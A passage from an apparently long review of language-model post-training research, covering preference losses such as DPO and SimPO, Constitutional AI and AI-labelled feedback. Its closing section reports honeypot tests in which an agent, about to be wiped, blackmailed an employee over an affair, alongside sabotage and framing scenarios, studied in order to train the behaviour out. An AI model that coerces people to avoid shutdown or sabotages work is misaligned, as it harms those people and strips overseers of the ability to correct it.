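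SimPO (simple preference optimization) changes more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

SimPO drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$, and requires the preferred answer to outscore the rejected one by a margin $\gamma$. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the first two changes tie the training score to the probabilities the model uses to generate text, because under DPO an answer can score well in training even though the model is unlikely to generate it. In *SimPO* (2024), raising the margin kept improving the model's ability to rank held-out pairs, but the win rate of its answers rose and then fell.

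SimPO is therefore itself a combined method. *RainbowPO* (2024) traces SimPO's length normalisation to an earlier method, ORPO, and notes that another, CPO, had already dropped the reference model.

Some preference objectives are written differently but are algebraically equivalent. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents a program that reduces preference objectives to a standard algebraic form, and applies it to 33 of them. Ten, including DPO, reduced to the same form, although some were derived from game theory and others from reward modelling. The program also put SimPO and ORPO in the same class, which fits poorly with results from training models with both.

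### Changing the data instead

"Unpacking DPO and PPO", a 2024 paper from the Tülu team, started from one SFT model and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn. Better preference data mattered most, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Replacing DPO with PPO on the same data improved results by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. A larger reward model added up to 5% in maths but little elsewhere, and extra prompts helped least.

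The team compared 14 preference datasets and found that the choice of which answer to label as preferred mattered more than the quality of the answers. The results cover only two algorithms and models from 2024, but they suggest that a comparison of two losses, each trained on a different dataset, will mostly measure the difference between the datasets.

### Twenty variants, one codebase

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and used a selection of them to train about 240 Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with preference pairs built from their own answers. Li kept the optimiser, learning rate and data order constant, so runs on the same pairs differed only in the loss.

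The largest experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 losses, using five seeds for each. One was plain DPO, and the other 19 were each compared with it. If none of the 19 differed from DPO and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%, assuming independent tests. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and accepted a difference only if its p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one) was below $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even if the tests aren't independent.

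| Loss | Accuracy (spread across seeds) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% (0.6) | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% (1.8) | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% (0.8) | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% (2.3) | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% (5.1) | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% (2.1) | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO passed, and it performed worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one percentage point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

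The data don't support the first half of that claim. Real effects are more likely to miss a stricter threshold, and this experiment had little margin. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has an ordinary 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. Widening the interval to match the Bonferroni threshold gives about −2 to +10 points, which is compatible with ORPO having no benefit and also with it having a very large one.

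Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. But DPO's own scores vary by 2.3 points. If the other loss's scores vary as much, the true difference would have to be about 4.6 points for an ordinary test to have that chance of detecting it, and nearly 8 points after the correction. None of the variants was significantly better, but showing that none is better would require a much larger experiment.

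### Seeds that changed nothing

The spreads in the table have a further problem. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets the order of the training examples using its own seed, which defaults to zero, and Li's code didn't change it. Runs with different seeds therefore used the same examples in the same order and mostly produced identical models. For example, DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

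Li found the bug, published it and warned that other distributed training studies probably share it. But 12 of the 20 loss functions in the large experiment still ended with byte-identical training losses across all five seeds, so the five runs for each may really be one. Every loss function in the results still shows some spread in accuracy, which identical models answering without randomness shouldn't have, and the paper doesn't explain where it comes from. A significance test assumes that this spread reflects chance differences in training, which nobody can be sure of here.

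Li then repaired the code and retrained five methods with three working seeds each. IPO scored 52.5%, 52.2% and 52.0%, and DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. Every IPO run beat every DPO run, by about three points on average. This sample is also small, but it's the cleanest evidence in the study, and it suggests the losses differ by more than one point.

SimPO's poor result at this size may come from its settings. Li used default settings for each loss instead of tuning them, and lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. With those values, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the other's by 5 for the formula to give the pair even odds, which means its tokens must be about 150 times as likely on average. Real answers rarely differ that much, so the loss would keep pushing the model in much the same way whatever it had learned. *SimPO* had already found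 that too large a margin makes the answers worse. The poor result can't be attributed to the formula itself until other settings have been tried.

ORPO scored 53.9%, almost 16 points higher than SimPO, although Gaikwad's program put the two in the same class. The program compared the preference part of the losses, but ORPO also has a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. Plain SFT scored 54.4% on this model, close to ORPO's score, so the imitation term may well account for ORPO's lead over DPO. Li didn't test that term separately.

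### A ranking that turns over

Li's most striking result is that the methods ranked differently at different model sizes. The table gives accuracy under two scoring rules. The strict rule accepts an answer only in the expected format, while the flexible rule extracts a number from whatever the model wrote. The strict scores at 1.5 billion parameters are from the repaired runs.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
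|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the strict rule, SimPO goes from last to first and SFT from first to last. Under the flexible rule, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO is fourth of five. SFT falls under both rules, while SimPO rises only under the strict one. Li acknowledges that formatting causes the reversal and interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally tidy answers. A less favorable explanation is that the model sometimes wrote more numbers after its answer, which the flexible rule picked up by mistake.

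Formatting affects scores even more in the 3-billion-parameter model. Before Li's training, it scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. SFT raised the strict score to about 18% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%, so whether the training helped or did considerable damage depends on the scoring rule. DPO also raised the strict score and lowered the flexible one, while SimPO lowered both.

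Li also changed the training method with model size, fully retraining the smaller models but using LoRA (low-rank adaptation) at 7 billion parameters. LoRA freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. To check whether it caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways and found little difference. Li calls this a 2×2 factorial, but full training at 7 billion parameters was too expensive to run, and without that fourth cell the interaction between size and LoRA can't be calculated. The comparison at 3 billion also used strict scores, which for that model mostly measure formatting.

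Li also did not rerun the 7-billion-parameter models after fixing the seeds. With 1,319 test questions, each score has a standard error of about one point before counting variation between training runs, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is uncertain even under the strict rule.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst method shrank from 19.3 points to 0.54 on harder competition problems, which is within the margin of error for a single score. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used in training. That seems right for this set-up, but the study used school maths, where software can check the answers, and no human preferences, so it is weak evidence about which loss makes a chatbot more helpful or less harmful.

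### Other families, tested in bulk

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison closer to ordinary alignment work. It tested 17 algorithms on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using two human-preference tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully and harmlessly in chat. Each algorithm got the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings, and the study took more than 3,500 training runs. The table shows the share of comparisons that some of the tuned models won against the SFT model, as judged by a larger Gemma model.

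| Algorithm | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

GRPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement-learning methods simpler than PPO, and DQN is best known for playing Atari games. The choice of algorithm clearly matters at the extremes. It's harder to tell whether it matters near the top because, with only 200 prompts per model, two algorithms can differ by about nine points by chance. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the judge is right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was always better than SFT would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO won 75%, a hint that the judge and the trained model may have some preferences in common, although chance could explain an excess that small.

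DPO and IPO tie on summaries but are 18 points apart on chat. That gap may not come from the loss, because the two methods may have learned from different data. Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences during training, and they don't describe IPO that way. Their use of online DPO also makes their PPO result hard to compare with the Tülu team's, where PPO beat a version of DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs.

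Li compares the 20-variant result with an older one about image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many new losses for training GANs. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions, using the same network design and the same number of randomly chosen settings for each. With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar quality, and none consistently beat the original GAN's standard loss. The reported improvements could have come from more tuning.

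The parallel is weaker than it looks, because Lucic and colleagues tuned every version and Li tuned none. Li's result shows what someone gets from training once with default settings, which is useful to know, but unlike Lucic's, it doesn't show how well the losses can perform when tuned.

### Why a detour through a reward model might help

In Li's repaired runs at 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO did best, reaching 58.0%, nearly nine points above DPO. GRPO kept generating new answers and receiving rewards for them during training, so it had more feedback than DPO as well as a different loss. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the extra feedback requires giving both methods the same feedback.

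Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compared two groups of models trained to summarize Reddit posts. One group learned directly from human preference pairs. For the other group, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both groups used the DPO loss with identical settings and the same number of training steps, so only the pairs differed.

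The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of data. It could also improve a model already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human labels.

This is odd, because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the labels used to train it. Swamy and colleagues also prove that both routes lead to the same model under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences. They consider five explanations for the gap and find each insufficient.

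- **Fresh samples are valuable in themselves.** The labels on those samples come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so the samples add no information about what people like.
- **Direct training fails to stay close to the reference model.** Both versions had the same form of penalty, and in earlier work an extra penalty for DPO didn't close the whole gap.
- **Online training is an easier optimisation problem.** Both versions used the same optimiser. Nearly tripling the number of online training examples, which should have helped if redundant examples make the search easier, barely changed the win rate.
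- **Reward models can learn from more varied data.** The gain persisted when all the pairs came from the SFT model alone, with GPT-4o as labeller.
- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a rule for judging from fewer examples. The online stage then searches only among models that do well by some simple rule, while direct training has to search through all models. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one of equal size.

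If that's right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this in two ways. First, they used two-word summaries, where there's hardly any writing to do, and online training gained at most about one point. Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Online training gained nothing here, although an extra round of direct training still helped slightly, so the models still had room to improve.

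Both tests came out as predicted, though each changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries also leave less variety among the 25 candidates, so ranking them can't achieve much. Swamy and colleagues say the rejected factors may still contribute. GPT-4o judged most of the comparisons, which raises the concern about length from the previous section, but the online models also did better on a likelihood-based measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o.

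*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) gives a case in which the explanation must hold. In this case, an answer has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect its reward. With $n$ labelled pairs, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, whereas a reward model fitted to find a few important features can have an error of about $k \log d / n$. With 1,000 features, 5 that matter and 10,000 pairs, and ignoring constants, these formulas give 0.1 for DPO and 0.0035 for the reward model.

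Shi and colleagues also show that DPO can have the advantage. If the reward model is too limited to represent what people want but the language model isn't, DPO does at least as well with unlimited data and sometimes better. They mention InstructGPT as an example of unequal capacity, since its reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest language model had 175 billion. A small reward model can therefore help or hurt, depending on how simple the preferences are.

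### Verdicts

- PPO's clipping rule gave it its advantage over TRPO: **reassigned**, to details of the code. On Walker2d, PPO's update rule still accounts for up to half of the advantage.
- Newer preference losses improve on plain DPO: **contested**. IPO beat DPO by three points in Li's repaired runs and lost to an online DPO by 18 points on Spangher and colleagues' chat task. Li's 20-loss experiment was too small to settle the question.
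- SimPO is the best of the tested losses at 7 billion parameters: **narrowed**, to LoRA training with strict scoring of the answer format.
- Online training with a reward model beats direct training on the same preference pairs: **narrowed**, to tasks where a good answer is easier to recognise than to write. The evidence comes mainly from summaries.

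## Constitutional AI and feedback from a stronger model

The preference-learning algorithms in the previous section all require judgments of which of two answers is better. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and nobody can read tens of thousands of them and predict what a model will learn from them. In December 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced all human labels of harm with a short list of written principles, the constitution, and had language models apply it.

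Constitutional AI is named for its principles, but the method also has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers, and it adds a reinforcement learning stage. Some later versions also take their labels from a model stronger than the one being trained. Any of these could account for the result.

### From a harmful answer to a harmless model

The procedure has seven steps. The first five make up the supervised stage, and the last two the reinforcement learning stage.

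1. Crowdworkers, and a language model imitating them, wrote 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. A model trained to be helpful, but not to be harmless, answered each prompt. In the wifi example, it recommended an app.
3. The researchers drew one of 16 principles at random and asked the same model to criticise its answer accordingly. The model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
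4. The model rewrote its answer to remove the harm. Steps 3 and 4 ran four times per prompt, with a new random principle each time.
5. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all of the roughly 731,000 revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary questions.
6. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received both answers and a principle, and chose the better answer.
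7. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning against it.

People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The labels in step 6 are probabilities rather than choices. If the feedback model gives option A a 70% chance, the reward model's target for A is 0.7.

| Ingredient | How to test it alone |
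|---|---|
| Written critique | Ask for a revision directly |
| Repeated revision | Stop after the first |
| Number of principles | Draw from a shorter list |
| Content of the principles | Swap in different or irrelevant ones |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | Start reinforcement learning from another model |
| AI labels of harm | Have people label the same pairs |
| Reasoning before labelling | Ask for the choice at once |
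| Reinforcement learning | Stop after step 5 |

### What the critiques add

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of the critiques by skipping step 3. They scored revisions written with and without a critique, using a 52-billion-parameter preference model (their term for a reward model) trained on human judgments of harm. With small models, the critiqued revisions scored better. With large models, there was no noticeable difference, although the critiqued revisions still scored slightly higher. The paper's introduction lists the benefit of critiques among the main findings without mentioning model size.

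Samples from the 52-billion-parameter model suggest why. Its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still usually less harmful. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody has mentioned children. If a mistaken critique still leads to a good revision, the critique's content probably has little effect. A placebo, such as a critique of an unrelated answer, would test this more directly.

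Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtler harms. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the inaccurate critiques, since a critique explains a revision only if the model relied on it.

The ablation also stops at scoring the revised answers. All the later training used critiqued revisions, so the ablation can't show whether a model trained on direct revisions would behave differently. The scores themselves may be unreliable, because Anthropic's earlier human labels had rewarded evasive answers, and a preference model trained on them may prefer a curt refusal to a thoughtful one.

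The same kind of preference model scored the responses after each of four rounds of revision. Harmlessness rose with each round, while helpfulness fell. Inspection showed that the first revision had usually removed most of the harm.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), Chacón Menke and Tan found that critique and revision sometimes failed at the critique step. They tested the method, without any training, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed one direction from the models' internal activations to suppress refusals, so that the models would comply with harmful requests. Harm fell most in the two Llama-based models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to identify the harm in their critiques, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

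That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that critiques help small models most. But suppressing refusals had also damaged Qwen's moral judgment, cutting its score from 73.7% to 53.7% on a test where guessing gives about 50%. The revision prompt also told every model to refuse if the question was harmful, whatever the critique had found. There was no direct-revision condition, so the critiques' contribution is unknown.

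*Reflect* (2026), a newer test, holds the principles fixed and compares models that have a constitution in their prompt with the same models running a multi-step process guided by that constitution. On one set of safety prompts, the share of answers violating a principle fell from 47.3% to 13.3% for a Claude model but only from 4.0% to 2.9% for a Mistral model. The extra steps therefore help, especially where the prompt alone does badly, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of individual steps from each other or from the effect of the additional computation.

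### Principles and the model that applies them

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles the model could draw from and found no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. They expected more principles to make the answers more varied, which would help reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure this.

The result is weak evidence about whether the principles matter. Many of the 16 were near-duplicates about harm in general, so removing some left others that served the same purpose. A better test would change the behavior the principles require.

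Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They generated questions that tempt a model to express a desire for power, survival, self-replication, risk or an identity of its own, and had a model write two answers to each. A feedback model labelled the pairs twice, first using principles aimed at each trait and then using a general principle, to prefer whatever is best for humanity. They trained a preference model with 175 billion parameters on each set of labels, so the two models differed only in the principles used to label their training data.

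The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits, but on the desire for an identity it led to the harmless choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In smaller preference models trained on labels from the general principle, most of the effect on these traits disappeared. Models of every size were trained on the same labels, so the smaller ones apparently failed to learn the pattern in them.

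Kundu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to compare the general principle with Anthropic's original constitution. The model trained on the general principle was almost as harmless as the one trained on the constitution and expressed much less desire for power. But its preference model had also been trained on different questions, about power and survival rather than ordinary harmful requests, and the answer pairs came from models of different sizes. The difference in questions alone might explain much of the improvement.

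*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested long and short constitutions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One version was trained on labels from 58 of Anthropic's principles. Another used 15 of those principles, which a statistical method had picked as stable and not redundant.

| Measure | Baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak test (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
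| Misuse test (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Win rate against the baseline, judged by the 58 principles | – | 0.455 | 0.459 |

Both constitutions made the model safer, and the short one did about as well as the long one. But a judge applying the principles themselves preferred the baseline's answers slightly more often. The trained models won over 60% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and under 25% on ethical sensitivity. This suggests that training on the labels taught a certain kind of caution rather than the constitution as a whole.

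The judge may partly explain this. It was another 8-billion-parameter Llama, and when Kyrychenko and colleagues had such a model choose between answers using one principle at a time, its choices matched human preferences only 57.8% of the time on average. The highest agreement they report was 68.5%, on helpfulness, for the principle "Choose the response that provides the better answer". That principle doesn't define "better", so the model must have used its own standard.

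*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) also concludes that different judges can produce different labels from the same constitution, because a list of principles doesn't specify which one applies or what to do when two conflict. A language model judge decides these cases using its own preferences, so the accuracy of the labels is partly due to the judge.

Principles still matter when they go against the judge model's preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with existing labels and finds principles that would reproduce them. It normally tests candidate principles and keeps the successful ones. When the researchers selected principles at random instead, agreement with the labels fell on every dataset. It fell most where the labels conflicted with the model's own preferences, dropping below chance.

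This may explain why the number of principles made no difference at Anthropic. Most language models already treat help with burglary as harmful, so a fifth principle against harm adds little information. A principle that requires something unusual adds more. However, the experiment covers only labelling. The matching training experiment would train one model on data labelled with irrelevant principles and another on data labelled with real ones.

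The reasons given for a rule may affect a model's behaviour less than the rule itself. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used model-written documents and other training to teach one model three constitutions that justified the same rules differently. They found little difference in behaviour.

### What reinforcement learning adds

After step 5, Anthropic's model was less harmful than the purely helpful model but more harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. After reinforcement learning, crowdworkers rated it less harmful than both. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to account for much of the gain.

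It also used nearly a million additional prompts and more computation, but another run helps to rule these out as explanations. Bai and colleagues used the same prompts for all their reinforcement-learning runs, including one that rewarded only helpfulness, and the model from that run became more harmful during training. More prompts and more reinforcement learning don't make a model harmless by themselves, so the labels must matter. The control isn't perfect, because the helpfulness run started from a pretrained model rather than the one trained on revisions.

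The comparison with human labels is less convincing. Anthropic collected those labels by asking crowdworkers only which answer was more harmless, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" often won. For the new tests, it told raters to prefer answers that explain the objection when both are equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore graded under different instructions from the ones used to collect its training labels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered its scores. Testing whether AI labels are better would require people to relabel the training pairs under the new instructions.

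The reinforcement learning stage can also work without the revisions. Kundu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and started from a model partly trained for helpfulness. Their 175-billion-parameter models still became harmless, but they did no matching run with revisions, so the results don't show how much the revisions would have added. Bai and colleagues had included the revisions mainly to shorten the reinforcement learning.

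The human helpfulness labels also mattered. Kundu and colleagues trained one model without them, and it became evasive after about 250 steps. It also did worse when crowdworkers compared models for harmlessness. The AI labels of harm seem to work best alongside human labels of something else.

Bai and colleagues also tested having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. On 438 difficult comparisons, this made large models' choices considerably more accurate. The assistant trained on the resulting labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. But the reasoning version also used a different feedback model, prompt format and treatment of the labels, so the results can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

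The treatment of the labels may have mattered a good deal. After reasoning, the feedback model was nearly always close to certain, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting every label to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula for preferences, a label of 98% asks for a reward gap of

$$\log\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.9$$

while a label of 60% asks for a gap of only 0.4. The cap keeps the choice but shrinks the incentive by about nine-tenths. Even so, too much training produced lectures and stock phrases. Asked whether white people are superior, one model rejected the idea and then assured the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

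### A stronger model behind the labels

Anthropic took the labels from its own language models, but replications on open models often take them from a stronger model. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied both stages to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but used DPO for the second stage and took the labels from GPT-4o. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%. The score on a conversation benchmark also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because the model did worse on the second turn.

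The trained model sometimes ended its answers by repeating the same polite closing and smiley over and over. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revisions and concluded that small models may struggle to improve themselves. Retraining without the emojis would test the simpler explanation that they caused the repetition. Zhang reports no score for the model between the two stages, so the safety gain could have come from the revisions, the labels or GPT-4o's greater ability.

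Sharma and colleagues separated the last two for instruction following when they tested the method that combined GPT-3.5 answers with GPT-4 labels.

The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and several base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the two-stage pipeline, 10% of the prompts went to SFT and 90% to preference training, because a Llama model had gained little from extending SFT beyond 10% of the prompts. Each preference pair contained one answer from the SFT model and one from the model whose answers it had been trained on. The comparison model was trained only with SFT, on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

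The evaluation was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Sharma and colleagues found that SFT on GPT-4's answers, without preference training, did at least as well as the full pipeline. They then added preference training to models that had started from GPT-4's answers, and it brought little or no further benefit. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

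To see whether the preference pairs were holding the weaker models back, they also swapped the pairs between two of them.

| Win rate after preference training | Pairs from Llama 7B | Pairs from Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

This is a small factorial design. Using Mistral's pairs adds 2.6 points for either model, and starting from Mistral adds 23.5 points with either set of pairs, so the estimated interaction is zero. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so there could still be a modest interaction, but the base model clearly matters far more than the source of the pairs.

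Sharma and colleagues suggest that preference training is limited by what the weaker model can already write. The objective behind DPO multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and one answer's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise about 20-fold. An answer the model gave once in a million times would still be very rare after a 20-fold increase, whereas SFT can teach it directly. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, imitating a good teacher beat preference training on a weak student's answers. The swap fits this explanation less well, since Llama gained little from Mistral's better answers.

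The first of the study's three main limits is that GPT-4 both gave the feedback and judged the results, using the same prompt. This should have favoured the feedback pipeline, so it is more surprising that the pipeline didn't win. But GPT-4 may also rate answers more highly when they resemble its own, which would favour the models that imitated it. Another judge might rank the two methods differently.

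Second, the preference training was offline DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Online training did better in Swamy and colleagues' comparison and might have made the feedback pipeline succeed.

Third, the study measured instruction following. Good examples may be enough to teach a model to write a recipe, but harmlessness also involves learning what to avoid, and preference pairs include examples of bad answers. The study therefore doesn't overturn Anthropic's result, which concerned harm and didn't depend on a stronger outside model.

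### Learning from two weak models

If preference training only passes on a stronger model's ability, it should fail when no stronger model is involved. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training. The original preference training recipe used answers from models with up to about 70 billion parameters and ratings from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000.

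Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from two small models and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. Scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT started at 57.2.

| Source of the preference pairs | Score of the preferred model | Score of the rejected model | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
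| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best of the cheap datasets worked as well as training on the original one. When GPT-4o relabelled that cheap dataset, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, which was not visibly different from the score with the size rule's labels, even though GPT-4o is the better labeller.

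The top row makes the teachers look weaker than they were. Qwen 2.5 3B matches Tülu on average but beats it on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and scores twice as high on a set of competition maths problems. Some of Tülu's improvement may therefore be ordinary learning from a better model. The third row is clearer evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 66.2 on school maths, well below Tülu's 76.0, yet training on its pairs raised Tülu to 79.8.

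In a toy experiment that illustrates the mechanism, a small Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, so the model had learned to keep adding headings beyond three. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairing answers that both had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. The last condition is a good placebo because it keeps the training procedure but removes the difference in heading count.

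Geng and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple classifier. The classifier is a list of weights $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the ideal weights $\theta^*$. Preference training moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. If the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines of their angles with $\theta^*$ are 0.59 and 0.31. The difference, 0.28, is positive, so the step has a component in the right direction even though both teachers are often wrong. The rest of the step is noise from their mistakes. With many weights, that noise rarely lines up with the student's own mistakes. In this example, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve a student that is already 80% accurate, provided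 there are more than 2,000 weights.

A difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers isn't always enough to improve a model. Training Tülu with DPO to prefer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one made it worse. Geng and colleagues suspect DPO was teaching it to avoid answers better than its own.

These results show that preference training doesn't need a stronger labeller, but they don't refute Sharma and colleagues' finding about pipelines that had one. The two studies differ on how much preference training adds after SFT on strong answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already trained on answers from people and GPT-4o, and it still gained six points. The choice of test doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Tülu's score on a newer version of AlpacaEval also rose, from 12.2 to 36.1. Geng and colleagues used pairs from different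 models and 271,000 prompts, several times as many as Sharma and colleagues used. Either might account for the difference.

### Verdicts

- Written critiques make revised answers less harmful: **narrowed**, to small models. Large ones did about as well when asked to revise directly.
- The principles determine what the model learns: **narrowed**, to cases where they ask for something the judge wouldn't choose anyway. A longer list of similar principles made no measurable difference.
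- Reinforcement learning on AI labels makes a model more harmless than fine-tuning on revisions alone: **confirmed**, although the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The same prompts without labels of harm made a model more harmful.
- AI labels of harm work better than human ones: **narrowed**, to raters whose instructions favour explained refusals over evasive ones.
- Learning from feedback produced the gains of pipelines that imitated GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4's labels: **reassigned**, to GPT-4's greater ability. Preference training can also work without a stronger model, as it did for Tülu.

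## Anthropic's training against blackmail and sabotage

Constitutional AI addressed harmful requests to chatbots. By 2025 Anthropic's models also worked as agents, using tools such as email and acting for long stretches without anyone checking each step. In tests, some of these agents did harm that nobody had asked for. In the best-known scenario, an agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude why*, a short Anthropic post for general readers, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score.

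Anthropic had changed several parts of its training in between. *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), tested many of the changes separately. It concluded that a model learns more from seeing why an act is right than from seeing the right act alone.

### Three explanations for the blackmail

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4. The main measure was its average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypots, scenarios designed to give it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic had pretrained the model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data couldn't have included it.

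Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. Safety training had rewarded this behaviour by accident.
2. Some other part of training, such as the part that builds skills, had a bad side effect.
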